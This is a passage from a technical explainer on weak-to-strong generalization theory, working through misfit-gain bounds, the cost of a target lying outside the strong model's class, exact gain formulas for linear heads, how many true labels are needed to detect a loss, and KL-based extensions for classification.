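Charikar and colleagues plot one point per task, with the misfit on the horizontal axis and the gain on the vertical axis. The points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, for misfits of up to about 0.35. The inequality alone would also allow points anywhere above the diagonal, but with linear heads the gain equals the misfit if the strong model is the exact projection. So the experiment mainly tests how close ordinary training comes to that projection. Gradient descent on 2,000 examples, or 125 for each weight of the head, evidently came close. Charikar and colleagues built realizability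 into the tasks, so the experiment is not evidence that real strong models satisfy it.

Further experiments used heads that do not form a convex set, because they apply a nonlinear function (tanh, sigmoid or ReLU) after the linear one. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The average of ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) is |z|/2, which is not the ReLU of any linear function of z, so averaging two such heads can produce a function outside the set. The misfit still predicted the gain well with each nonlinear function. These tests also relaxed realizability, since the strong model's representation was an eight-layer network trained on sample tasks instead of the ideal representation.

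The formula for the difference between gain and misfit may explain why the two still matched. If V is a smooth curved surface, the line from w to s, the nearest point on V, meets the surface at a right angle. If the target is on or near the surface and not far from s, the line from s to the target runs almost along the surface. The two lines are then nearly perpendicular, which makes the extra term small. In the example with two constants, the class has no such surface, and training ends far from the target. The tests are encouraging for models whose classes curve gently near the solution, but they cover only three functions and small networks. Xu and colleagues note that the classes used in modern classification are typically not convex, because classification models end in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.

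### Errors that survive training

The theorem puts no lower limit on the misfit, which is zero whenever the weak model belongs to V. If V is rich enough to express every weak model, exact minimization always gives zero misfit, even though such a class is also the most likely to contain the target.

According to Li and Cai, when the heads are linear, the weak model's errors that the strong class can express are "inherited in full", even if they are a small share of the weak model's total error. Under realizability, the strong ceiling is perfect accuracy, so any error that remains after training on unlimited weak labels is inherited.

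In practice, a student does not always copy everything that its class can express. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, studied linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example. This method learns the directions in which the features vary most and barely learns the others. The student inherits the teacher's error in full in the directions it has learned, but only part of it in the others. Incomplete training can therefore protect the student from some of the teacher's errors, but the student also learns less of the target in the directions it barely learns.

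Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a similar division for models trained on finite samples. The strong model replicates errors that align with its principal representations, which are, roughly, the parts of its features that a sample of the available size captures reliably. It does not replicate the remaining errors on new inputs, even if it has fitted the weak labels perfectly on its training inputs. The misfit in the theorem is an average over P, so developers have to measure it on inputs that the strong model did not train on. A model that had memorized its labels would have zero misfit on its training inputs, whatever its gain.

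Xue and colleagues also criticize Charikar and colleagues' analysis for assuming that the strong model has a good representation while leaving out the role of the weak model's representation. The theorem holds for an arbitrary weak model, so it does not show before training which supervisors' errors the strong model will filter out.

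## A target just outside the class: the cost of ε

Projecting the weak model onto V brings it closer to every member of V. A target just outside V is close to one of those members, the best-in-class function, so most of the improvement should carry over to the target. Charikar and colleagues made this precise in their second theorem, which also assumes a finite sample of weak labels, whereas the first assumed an unlimited number.

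Let f_V be the best-in-class function, so that d(f_V, f*) = ε. The strong model trains on n inputs drawn independently from P, each with the weak model's label, and ŝ is the member of V with the lowest average squared error on those labels. V is still convex, and the outputs of the target, the weak model and every function in V stay within fixed limits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

d(ŝ, f*) ≤ d(w, f*) − d(ŝ, w) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4)).

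Here C is a constant that measures the complexity of the set of heads, and O(√ε) is a term that is at most some constant times √ε when ε is small. Without the last three terms, this is the first theorem with ŝ in place of s. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether an ε of 0.01 is small enough. The proof does give an explicit expression for how much ε adds to the bound.

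### From the best-in-class function back to the target

With unlimited labels, the trained model is the exact projection s, and the argument has three steps.

1. The best-in-class function belongs to V, so the first theorem holds with f_V in the target's place: d(s, f_V) ≤ d(w, f_V) − d(s, w).
2. Root-mean-square distances obey the triangle inequality, so √d(s, f*) ≤ √d(s, f_V) + √ε. Squaring both sides gives d(s, f*) ≤ d(s, f_V) + ε + 2√(ε·d(s, f_V)).
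3. The same inequality for the weak model gives d(w, f_V) ≤ d(w, f*) + ε + 2√(ε·d(w, f*)).

Writing A for d(s, f_V), the strong model's distance to the best-in-class function, and combining the three steps gives

d(s, f*) ≤ d(w, f*) − d(s, w) + 2ε + 2√(ε·d(w, f*)) + 2√(ε·A).

All outputs are bounded, so the weak model's error and A are each at most a fixed constant. When ε is small, the two square roots are therefore much larger than 2ε, and the total is of order √ε.

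The square root appears because errors are squared distances. Suppose a model is at a root-mean-square distance r from the target, and the target moves directly away from it by √ε. The error rises from r² to (r + √ε)², an increase of 2r√ε + ε. For r = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, the increase is 0.0101, about a hundred times ε. The increase is of order ε only if r is about as small as √ε, and r is usually much larger for weak models.

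### Where n^(−1/4) comes from

For finite samples, Charikar and colleagues use a uniform convergence argument. With high probability, the largest gap, over all functions in V, between the average squared error on the sample and the average over P is of order √(C/n), plus a similar term for δ. Since ŝ has the lowest error on the sample, its misfit over P exceeds the minimum, d(s, w), by at most twice that gap.

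As in the realizable case, the squared distance between ŝ and s is at most this excess. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) states this property of convex classes as a lemma for squared loss and any distribution of inputs and labels. So d(ŝ, s) is of order n^(−1/2). One more triangle inequality then gives

d(ŝ, f*) ≤ d(s, f*) + d(ŝ, s) + 2√(d(s, f*)·d(ŝ, s)).

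The last term contains the square root of a quantity of order n^(−1/2), and that square root is of order n^(−1/4). As with ε, a small squared distance has a much larger square root, which is multiplied by the strong model's own error.

This rate is slow, since halving the term takes 16 times as much data. Charikar and colleagues' synthetic tests used n = 2,000 and a linear head on 16 features, so C = 16 if we count one for each weight. With the constant set to 1, (C/n)^(1/4) is 0.30. The misfits in their realizable test reached only about 0.35, so a term this large would cancel almost all of the guaranteed gain. Yet the gains in that test closely matched the misfits.

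The slow rate comes at least partly from the method of proof. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory behind neural networks, explains that a bound covering all functions in a class at once generally can't shrink faster than n^(−1/2), but that the error of the function that best fits the sample can approach the lowest error in the class faster. For convex classes under squared loss, faster rates are possible even when the best predictor is outside the class. Weak-to-strong training is such a case, because the strong model is trained to fit the weak model, which is outside V whenever the misfit is positive. If the excess misfit shrinks like C/n, it is of order 0.008 in the example instead of 0.09, and the final term is of order 0.09 instead of 0.30.

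### A shorter bound

The explicit expression for the error due to ε is also larger than necessary. When the strong model is the exact projection, a few lines of algebra that are not in Charikar and colleagues' paper give a shorter bound.

1. By the exact formula in the previous section, the gain equals the misfit plus 2·E[(w − s)(s − f*)].
2. The difference s − f* is the sum of s − f_V, which lies inside the class, and f_V − f*, which leads out of it. The first part contributes 2·E[(w − s)(s − f_V)]. This is at least zero, because the angle at s between the directions to w and to any member of V is at least 90 degrees.
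3. The second part contributes 2·E[(w − s)(f_V − f*)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, which here are √misfit and √ε. This part therefore lowers the gain by at most 2√(misfit·ε).

The result is

gain ≥ misfit − 2√(misfit·ε).

The right-hand side is positive when the misfit is greater than 4ε. Equivalently, the strong model is guaranteed to improve on the weak model if their root-mean-square disagreement is more than twice the target's root-mean-square distance from the class. For the curved target x + 0.3·x² and a strong model restricted to straight lines, ε is 0.008, so a misfit above 0.032 guarantees an improvement.

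The factor of 4 has a geometric explanation. The points equally far from s and w form a flat boundary halfway between them, at a distance of ½√misfit from s. All of V lies on the far side of s from w, so every member of V, including f_V, is at least ½√misfit from the boundary. The target is √ε away from f_V. If ε is less than misfit/4, then √ε is less than ½√misfit, so the target is on the same side of the boundary as s and is closer to s than to w.

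The short bound is never weaker than the explicit expression in the proof. The distance from s to w is √misfit. By the triangle inequality, this is at most √A + √ε + √d(w, f*), the length of the route through f_V and f*. Multiplying both sides by 2√ε shows that 2√(misfit·ε) is at most the sum of the three terms in the proof.

The inequality also limits how much harm training on weak labels can do, even though a small ε may remove much of the guaranteed gain. Its right-hand side equals (√misfit − √ε)² − ε, which is at least −ε. So with unlimited labels and exact minimization over a convex class, the strong model's error can exceed the weak model's by at most ε, whatever the weak model is. The worst case occurs when the weak model is perfect, as in the earlier example where the target and the weak model were the same curve. There the weak model's error was zero and the strong model's was ε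 = 0.008.

The same algebra covers imperfect training. Suppose the trained model's misfit is η above the minimum, where η is no greater than the trained model's squared distance to f_V. Repeating the argument along the line from the trained model to f_V adds another error term of at most 2√(η·d(ŝ, f_V)). For η = 0.0001 and d(ŝ, f_V) = 0.16, this is 0.008.

### The two-coordinate example with a shifted target

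In the earlier example with two coin flips, u and v, the target was u, or (1, 0). The strong model could learn only multiples of u, and the weak model was (0.6, 0.5). If the target is instead (1, 0.1), it depends slightly on v. The best-in-class function is still (1, 0), and ε is 0.1² = 0.01.

The weak labels have not changed, so the strong model again learns (0.6, 0) and the misfit is still 0.25. The weak model's error is now 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and the strong model's is 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17. The gain is 0.15, which equals the short bound, 0.25 − 2√(0.25·0.01).

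An ε of 0.01 therefore reduces the gain by 0.10. Only 0.01 of this comes from the strong model, whose error rose from 0.16 to 0.17 because it can't respond to v. The other 0.09 comes from the weak model, whose error fell from 0.41 to 0.32 because its response to v, which used to be entirely wrong, is now partly right. The strong model discards all of that response.

The terms in Charikar and colleagues' proof give a looser bound. They allow the strong model an error of up to 0.32 − 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.113 + 0.08, or about 0.28, which guarantees a gain of only 0.04. Most of the slack comes from the second step of the proof, which allows for the target lying on the line from s through f_V, beyond f_V. With a linear head, the line from f_V to the target is always perpendicular to the class. The strong model's error is then exactly A + ε, or 0.17, whereas that step allows 0.25.

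The target's distance from the class varies across the rows of the table. The weak and strong models are the same as before, and the misfit is 0.25 in every row. The short bound depends only on the misfit and ε, so its column holds for any problem with these values, while the last column also depends on the errors in this example.

| ε | ε as a share of the misfit | Target | Guaranteed gain, short bound | Guaranteed gain, terms in the published proof |
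|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 25% | (1, 0.25) | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0.04 | 16% | (1, 0.2) | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| 0.01 | 4% | (1, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.0025 | 1% | (1, 0.05) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0% | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The actual gain equals the short bound in every row. Similar examples exist for any misfit and any ε, so no proof that uses only these two numbers can improve the guarantee or remove its √ε. The guarantee falls fastest when ε is close to zero. An ε of 1% of the misfit removes a fifth of the guaranteed gain, and going from 1% to 4% removes another fifth. But the guarantee approaches the full misfit as ε shrinks to zero, so the first theorem is still approximately right for a target very close to the class.

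The examples in the table are the worst case for their ε, because the target lies outside the class in the same direction as the part of the weak labels that the strong model drops. If the target were (1, −0.1), ε would still be 0.01, but the weak model's response to v would be more wrong, and the gain would be 0.35. Li and Cai give an exact formula for linear learners that accounts for this direction.

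To apply the threshold, a developer needs some knowledge of ε, which can't be obtained from the weak labels. The error of any function in V on true labels is an upper bound on ε, so a strong model trained on true labels for a similar task could indicate roughly how large ε is. With true labels for the task itself, the developer could measure the gain directly.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers exact realizability a reasonable assumption for language models trained on very large collections of text. The short bound requires much less than exact realizability, but a small ε alone does not guarantee improvement. For example, the bound guarantees no improvement if ε is 0.001 and the strong model copies its supervisor so closely that the misfit is only 0.002.

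### The same square root under another loss

Yao and colleagues extended the second theorem to a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They treat a model's outputs over all inputs as a single distribution and compare two models by the divergence between their distributions. Because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, they write the errors as exact sums with remainder terms. They then bound the remainders with Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total absolute difference between two distributions by a constant times the square root of their divergence. The result again includes a term of order √ε, which is missing from the theorem as displayed but appears in the remark below it and in the proof.

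Yao and colleagues state their finite-sample terms as n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/4), but their proof does not fully support the faster rate. They bound the integral of the log-ratio between two models' outputs, in which positive and negative differences can cancel. The next step requires a bound on the integral of the absolute value, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that at the n^(−1/4) rate.

### Synthetic tests outside the class

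Charikar and colleagues tested the second theorem with the same kind of artificial task as the first, but this time the strong model had a representation of its own instead of the ideal one. They produced the representations in two ways:

- **Pretraining.** They trained an eight-layer network for the strong model and a two-layer network for the weak model on the same 10 sample tasks, with 2,000 examples of each.
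- **Perturbation.** They copied the ideal network and added independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the strong model and 0.05 for the weak model.

The rest of the procedure matched the realizable test, including the use of 100 new tasks. The inputs came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500 in each coordinate. Every training stage used the Adam optimizer for 1,000 epochs, with batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.001. Unrestricted linear heads on such inputs violate the theorem's assumption that all outputs are bounded, but only the finite-sample terms depend on that assumption, since the short bound holds without it.

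In both versions, the gain was again almost exactly equal to the misfit. With linear heads, the gain can differ from the misfit by up to 2√(misfit·ε) in either direction, but the difference is zero if the part of the target outside V is uncorrelated with the part of the weak labels that the strong model drops. The plots don't show ε, so we can't tell from them whether ε was tiny or the correlation was close to zero. They do show that the worst case in the table is not typical of randomly generated tasks.

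Charikar and colleagues then swapped the two models' roles, giving the supervisor the eight-layer network, or the copy with less noise, and the student the worse representation. The plots mirrored the earlier ones, and each student lost about as much accuracy as its misfit. The short bound explains this loss. The supervisor's labels were almost the same as the true ones, so the student's misfit was close to its own ε, well below the threshold of 4ε. Its loss was also about ε, the most the bound allows.

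The same reversal occurred without a swap when there was little data for learning the representations. With 5 sample tasks of 250 examples each, the two-layer network learned a better representation than the eight-layer one, and the "strong" model again lost accuracy by training on the weak model's labels. Charikar and colleagues concluded that the quality of the representation, not expressive power alone, should determine which model counts as strong. During fine-tuning, both models have 16 features and a linear head, so the extra layers help only if they produce features that bring V closer to the target.

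Yao and colleagues repeated the pretrained and perturbed tests with their KL-based loss, using a 16-layer ideal network and much larger perturbations, with standard deviations of 0.1 for the strong model and 3 for the weak model. The gains again clustered around the misfits. Gains and misfits agree less closely on real data. In some of Charikar and colleagues' tests on molecules, the misfit was larger than the weak model's entire error, which can't happen if the target is in the class and the strong model is the exact projection.

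## A linear strong model: the exact gain and why its sign can be hidden

The guarantees so far are inequalities that hold for any convex class. If V is a linear space, as it is for linear heads, the gain has an exact formula. Li and Cai derived this formula and used it to show that the same unlabelled data can be compatible with both a gain and a loss.

### Inside and outside the class

Every function splits into an inside part, which is its projection onto V, and an outside part, which is the remainder. When V is a linear space, the outside part is uncorrelated with every member of V, meaning their product averages to zero.

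The target's inside part is f_V, the best-in-class function. Its outside part is r = f* − f_V, with mean square ε. The weak model's inside part is the trained strong model s, because training computes the projection. Its outside part is q = w − s, the part of the weak labels that the strong model does not fit. The mean square of q is the misfit.

The two models differ from the target by

s − f* = (s − f_V) − r,

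w − f* = (s − f_V) + (q − r).

In both lines, the first bracket lies in V and the rest lies outside it, so the mean squares add up:

strong model's error = d(s, f_V) + ε,

weak model's error = d(s, f_V) + d(q, r),

gain = d(q, r) − ε.

The weak model's error has an inside part, d(s, f_V), and an outside part, d(q, r). The strong model has the same inside error. Training sets the outside part of its prediction to zero, which replaces the outside error d(q, r) with ε. The strong model therefore has a smaller error than the weak model exactly when zero is closer to r than q is.

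In one of Li and Cai's examples, the weak models have an average squared error of 5 and ε is 2. If 4 of the 5 lies outside the class, the strong model's average error is 1 + 2 = 3. If only 1 lies outside, the strong model's average error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the weak models' error.

### Relating the gain to the misfit

A developer can compute q from the two models but does not know r. Expanding d(q, r) separates the known part from the unknown part:

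gain = misfit − 2·E[q·r].

In the realizable case, r is zero, so the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise, the correction depends on how the weak model's outside error, q − r, relates to r. If the two are uncorrelated, E[q·r] = ε and the gain is misfit − 2ε. With a misfit of 0.25 and an ε of 0.01, the gain is 0.23, compared with 0.15 in the worst case for these values.

More generally, let ρ be the correlation between the outside error and r, measured without subtracting means. The correction is then 2ε + 2ρ·√(ε·d(q, r)). The √ε in the general theorem is therefore needed only when the weak model's outside error is aligned with the part of the target that the strong model can't express. If ρ is near zero, the correction is about 2ε, which is much smaller when ε is small.

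To see how much alignment can reduce the gain, suppose that the weak model's outside part is λ times the target's, so q = λr. The misfit is then λ²ε. The outside error is (λ − 1)·r, so the gain is (λ − 1)²ε − ε = λ(λ − 2)ε.

| λ | Misfit | Gain | Misfit at ε = 0.01 | Gain at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 25ε | 35ε | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| −1 | ε | 3ε | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ε | −ε | 0.01 | −0.01 |
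| 2 | 4ε | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 25ε | 15ε | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The gain is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals −ε because the weak model has the outside part exactly right and the strong model discards it. At λ = 2, the weak model overstates r by a factor of two, which gives the same error as leaving it out, as the strong model does, so the gain is zero. The misfit at λ = 2 is 4ε, the threshold from the previous section. For every λ ≥ 0, the gain equals the short bound.

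The last row is the running example, with the target at (1, 0.1) and the weak model at (0.6, 0.5). The first row is the same example with the sign of the weak model's outside part reversed.

The formula takes a simpler form if β denotes the slope of the least-squares fit of the target on q, which is E[q·f*] divided by the misfit. Since q is uncorrelated with f_V, E[q·f*] equals E[q·r], and

gain = misfit·(1 − 2β).

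The slope β measures how much of the dropped part was correct. The gain equals the misfit at β = 0, where the dropped part was pure error, and minus the misfit at β = 1, where all of it was correct. The gain is zero at β = ½. In the table, β is 1/λ.

### Two targets with the same unlabelled data

Li and Cai constructed two problems that look identical without true labels. They extended the earlier coin-flip example to three coins, so a function is now a point (a, b, c). The strong model can use only the first two coins. The weak model is (2, 1, 1), so the strong model learns (2, 1, 0) and the misfit is 1.

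The target is either (0.5, 0, 1) or (−0.5, 0, −1). In both cases ε = 1, because the strong model's output cannot depend on the third coin.

| | Target (0.5, 0, 1) | Target (−0.5, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Strong model's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| β | 1 | −1 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The inputs, the weak labels and the trained strong model are the same for both targets. Any procedure that uses only these therefore gives the same answer for both, or gives each answer with the same probability if it is randomized. Since the gain has opposite signs on the two targets, the procedure's error probabilities add up to 1, so on at least one target it gets the sign wrong at least half the time. Getting more unlabelled data, training more strong models on the weak labels, or even knowing ε would not help.

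The example is not especially strange. All the functions are bounded, and a strong model trained on true labels would have an error of 1, well below the weak model's in either case. The sign is hidden because the misfit is too small relative to ε. If a developer knows only that the target's distance from the class is at most ε, Li and Cai show that the possible gains fill the whole interval

misfit ± 2√(ε·misfit).

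Here the interval runs from −1 to 3, and the two targets give its endpoints. The 4ε threshold is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. Above it, every target within the allowed distance gives a gain, while below it some give a gain and others a loss. The upper end of the interval is positive whenever the misfit is positive, so unlabelled data and a limit on ε can sometimes establish that training helped, but never that it did harm.

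### What realizability settles

If the developer knows that the target belongs to V, the term E[q·r] is zero and the misfit measures the gain exactly. Realizability thus lets the developer measure the improvement without true labels. The data cannot establish realizability, because the weak labels are equally consistent with targets inside and outside V.

Even then, the misfit does not determine how accurate the strong model is. Li and Cai removed the third coin from both targets in their example, leaving (0.5, 0, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0). This makes the problem realizable. The gain is now 1 for both targets, but the strong model's error is 3.25 for the first and 7.25 for the second. A second weak model, (−2, 1, −1), produces the same gain with the two errors swapped, so a developer without true labels can't tell which supervisor to use.

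The equality also requires training to compute the projection. Regularization and early stopping usually shrink predictions towards zero, which changes the formula. Li and Cai illustrate this with a learner that outputs half of whatever label it receives. Suppose the target is the constant 1 and the class contains all constants. Given perfect labels, the learner outputs 0.5 and has an error of 0.25, so it does worse than its supervisor even though the problem is realizable. If the weak labels are always 2, it outputs 1 and makes no error.

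### The number of true labels needed

Without realizability, the developer lacks only one number, the average of q·f*. To estimate it, the developer needs a random sample of inputs with true labels, which Li and Cai call anchors. The developer multiplies each label by the value of q at that input, averages the products, and subtracts twice the result from the misfit. The labels may be noisy, but the noise must average to zero at each input, since a systematic error would bias the estimate.

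In the two-target example, a single noiseless label is enough to tell the targets apart, because its product with the third coin is positive for one target and negative for the other. Noisy labels and small gains make the task harder. For a case with a misfit of 1 and an ε of about ¼, close to the break-even point, Li and Cai calculated the exact probability that the estimated gain has the wrong sign:

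Φ(−γ√n / (2σ)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, γ is the size of the gain or loss, σ is the standard deviation of the label noise and n is the number of labels. With σ = 1, reducing this probability to 5% takes about 43 labels if γ is 0.5 and about 1,080 if γ is 0.1. Their lower bound shows that any method would need at least about 320 in the second case. The cost grows as 1/γ², so the expensive cases are those in which training makes little difference either way.

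These numbers do not depend on how many features the strong model has, because the labels are used only to test the trained model, not to fit its weights. With several supervisors, the number of labels needed depends on how much their dropped parts differ. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the supervisors had the same dropped part, the number of labels needed to get every sign right 90% of the time stayed at about 100 to 110 as the number of supervisors rose from 2 to 256. When the dropped parts were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

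Choosing how to weight m supervisors is a separate problem because it depends on errors inside the class. The developer must estimate up to m − 1 averages from n labels. The expected excess error over the best weighting is at most v²·(m − 1)/n, where v² is an upper limit on the mean squared label at any input. With 5 supervisors, 400 labels and v² = 1, this bound is 0.01.

### Swapping the weak and strong models

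The role-swap experiment from the previous section shows the hidden sign in practice. When Charikar and colleagues gave the student the better representation, the gains were almost equal to the misfits, so β was close to 0 and the part the student dropped was almost entirely error. When they gave the supervisor the better representation instead, the gains were close to minus the misfits, so β was close to 1, as in the λ = 1 row of the table.

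A developer who saw only the misfits could not have told these two arrangements apart. A few hundred true labels would probably have been enough to do so, because in each arrangement the gain or loss was about as large as the misfit.

### A supervisor that lacks part of the target

Suppose the supervisor misses a term c·z in the target, where z has mean square 1 and is uncorrelated with everything else in the target and with both models' outputs. This term adds c² to each model's error and changes neither the gain nor the misfit. This is true even if the strong model's class contains z, because a strong model trained on weak labels that do not vary with z does not learn to use z. The strong model can therefore have a large error that nobody can detect without true labels, even when the problem is realizable and the gain matches the misfit exactly.

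In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) studied a nonlinear version of this problem. Knowledge distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, usually to obtain a smaller model. In their analysis, the true rule, the teacher and the student are all networks with one hidden layer. The teacher has the same structure as the true rule, except that it lacks one extra input signal that every hidden unit of the true rule receives.

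Hara and Hino proved that strengthening the missing signal leaves the student's imitation error exactly unchanged but always increases its error on the true rule. The first half follows from the design, since the teacher's labels do not depend on the signal. The size of the effect is more informative. At the highest strength they tested, the signal supplied about 13% of the variance of each hidden unit's input. With 12 hidden units in the true rule, the student's true error then exceeded its imitation error by about 0.27, while the imitation error of large students was only about 0.09. (They define both errors as half the mean squared difference.)

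This gap grows roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units, because the shared signal pushes all of them in the same direction and its effects add up. Making the student larger hardly changes the gap. By Hara and Hino's formulas, about 0.23 of the 0.27 is the extra variance that the signal gives the true rule. They contrast this with earlier linear models in which the teacher's errors were random. In those models, a student with a suitable learning rate could average out the errors and beat its teacher. Here the labels don't contain the signal, so averaging can't recover it.

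The gain is unaffected only if the strong model's output is uncorrelated with the missing term. Li and Cai give an example where they are correlated, again with three coins. The target is (1, 1, 2) or (1, 1, −2), and the supervisor can use only the first coin. Trained correctly on true labels, the supervisor learns (1, 0, 0) for both targets, with an error of 5. The strong model has a single feature, (1, −1, 2), which mixes the supervisor's coin with the other two. Its best fit to the weak labels is one sixth of this feature.

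By imitating the supervisor's response to the first coin, the strong model also learns a response to the third. For the first target, this response has the right sign, and the strong model's error is 4.83, a gain of 0.17. For the second, it has the wrong sign, and the error is 7.5, a loss of 2.5. In the earlier pair of targets, a developer could have told a gain from a loss by knowing the weak model's error. Here that error and ε are the same for both targets, and even a developer who also knew exactly how the supervisor was trained would need true labels to tell which had occurred.

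## Classification: realizability under cross-entropy and KL divergence

The guarantees so far use squared loss, but developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy. Suppose an input belongs to class 1 with true probability p, and a model gives it probability q. The cross-entropy is −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q). It equals the KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

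plus the entropy of p, which is the same for every model. A gain in cross-entropy is therefore a gain of the same size in KL divergence. Mulgund and Pabbaraju used this fact to extend the misfit theorem to classification, while keeping the assumption of exact realizability.

The target f*(x) is now the probability that input x belongs to class 1, and realizability requires V to contain this probability function. A function that makes the right decisions is not enough. For example, if f* is 0.55 everywhere, a model that always outputs 0.9 makes the best possible decisions, but its KL error is 0.41. If the input fully determines the label, f* takes only the values 0 and 1, which a softmax layer with finite weights can approach but never output.

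### The Pythagorean inequality for Bregman divergences

Every Bregman divergence comes from a strictly convex function ψ. It is the height of the curve at x above the tangent drawn at y:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)·(x − y).

Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives squared loss, and ψ(p) = p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) gives KL divergence. The order of the arguments usually matters. For example, KL(0.8‖0.5) is 0.193, but KL(0.5‖0.8) is 0.223.

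Any three points satisfy an exact identity, which generalizes the law of cosines:

D(x, z) = D(x, y) + D(y, z) + (x − y)·(ψ′(y) − ψ′(z)).

For KL divergence, ψ′(p) is the logit of p, ln(p/(1 − p)). Now let y be the member of a convex set that minimizes D(y, z), and let x be any other member. A small step from y towards x stays in the set, so it can't reduce the divergence from z. This means that the last term is at least zero, and

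D(x, z) ≥ D(x, y) + D(y, z).

The inequality also holds for divergences averaged over inputs. With x as the target, y as the strong model and z as the weak model, it becomes Mulgund and Pabbaraju's Theorem 4.1, which states that for any Bregman divergence, the gain is at least the misfit if the class is convex and contains the target. The theorem also assumes that functions whose divergence from a fixed point shrinks to zero must converge to that point. This condition is mild, and KL divergence satisfies it.

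Their Corollary 4.2 is the version for cross-entropy (XE):

XE(f*‖s) ≤ XE(f*‖w) − KL(s‖w), averaged over inputs.

The weak labels must be probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If the weak model gave only hard labels, KL(s‖w) would be infinite for any strong model that was less than certain.

Suppose there is a single input, the strong model can output any probability from 0.6 to 0.9, and the weak label is 0.5. The strong model outputs 0.6, the closest it can get, and the misfit is KL(0.6‖0.5) = 0.020. If the true probability is 0.8, the weak model's error is 0.193 and the strong model's is 0.092. The gain is 0.101, about five times the misfit. The gain exceeds the misfit by 0.081, which is the last term of the identity: (0.8 − 0.6) times 0.405, the difference between the logits of 0.6 and 0.5.

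### Why the strong model's output comes first

Measuring error by cross-entropy on true labels corresponds to a KL divergence with the target f* as its first argument: KL(f*‖s) for the strong model s and KL(f*‖w) for the weak model w. For the Pythagorean inequality to hold with these errors, the misfit must be KL(s‖w), with the strong model first. Ordinary training on weak labels minimizes KL(w‖s) instead.

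The order of the arguments in the KL divergence can change what the strong model learns. Suppose two equally likely inputs have weak labels of 0.5 and 0.9, and the strong model must give both inputs the same probability. The target is also the same for both inputs, so the problem is realizable. If the strong model is the first argument, training averages the logits of the weak labels, which gives a probability of 0.75. If the weak model is the first argument, training averages the probabilities, which gives 0.7.

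| Order in training | Strong model's output | Misfit | Gain if target is 0.6 | Gain if target is 0.75 | Gain if target is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model first | 0.75 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Weak model first | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.068 |

When the strong model is the first argument of the KL divergence, the gain equals the misfit for every target. The usual argument order does better when the target is 0.6, but its misfit does not guarantee a minimum gain, as the last column shows.

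Even so, ordinary training can't make the strong model worse than the weak one if the class is convex and contains the target. Mulgund and Pabbaraju don't give the argument, which is as follows. No small step from s towards f* reduces KL(w‖s), so the sum of f*·w/s over the classes, averaged over inputs, is at most 1. The gain is the average of the sum of f*·ln(s/w). By Jensen's inequality, the gain is at least minus the logarithm of the first average, and is therefore at least zero.

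### Averaging k output layers

The theorem assumes that V is convex in probabilities, but the usual output layer does not satisfy this. For example, with a single feature z, one logistic head can always output 0.5 and another can have logit 4z. The average of their probabilities has a logit of 0 at z = 0, about 1.05 at z = 1 and about 1.10 at z = 2. A logistic head's logit is a linear function of z, so no such head can match these values. The average also never exceeds 0.75. Softmax layers for more classes have the same problem.

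The class is convex in logits, where it consists of all linear functions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that swapping the arguments of a Bregman divergence gives another Bregman divergence in the transformed coordinates. Applying the Pythagorean inequality to the logits shows that ordinary training of a single softmax layer satisfies

KL(s‖f*) ≤ KL(w‖f*) − KL(w‖s)

when the target is in the class. This is a real improvement, but in an error that puts the target second. It is not the cross-entropy on true labels, and it is infinite for any model that is less than certain when the true labels are certain.

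Mulgund and Pabbaraju restore convexity by enlarging the class of strong models. Their strong model has k softmax layers on the same features and outputs a weighted average of the layers' probabilities. They fit both the layers and the averaging weights by minimizing KL(s‖w). The gain is then at least the misfit minus an error of order 1/√k for two classes, or √(c/k) for c classes.

The proof compares the trained model with the best mixture of any number of layers:

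1. The set of all mixtures is convex and contains the target, so Corollary 4.2 applies to its best member.
2. This best mixture may involve a huge number of layers. Drawing k of them at random according to their weights, and averaging those, gives the right probabilities on average. The randomness adds an expected misfit of order c/k, and at least one possible draw does no worse than the expectation.
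3. By the Pythagorean inequality, a trained model with an excess misfit of order c/k is also within a KL divergence of order c/k of the best mixture.
4. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a difference in probabilities of order √(c/k), and the error on the target changes by an amount of the same order.

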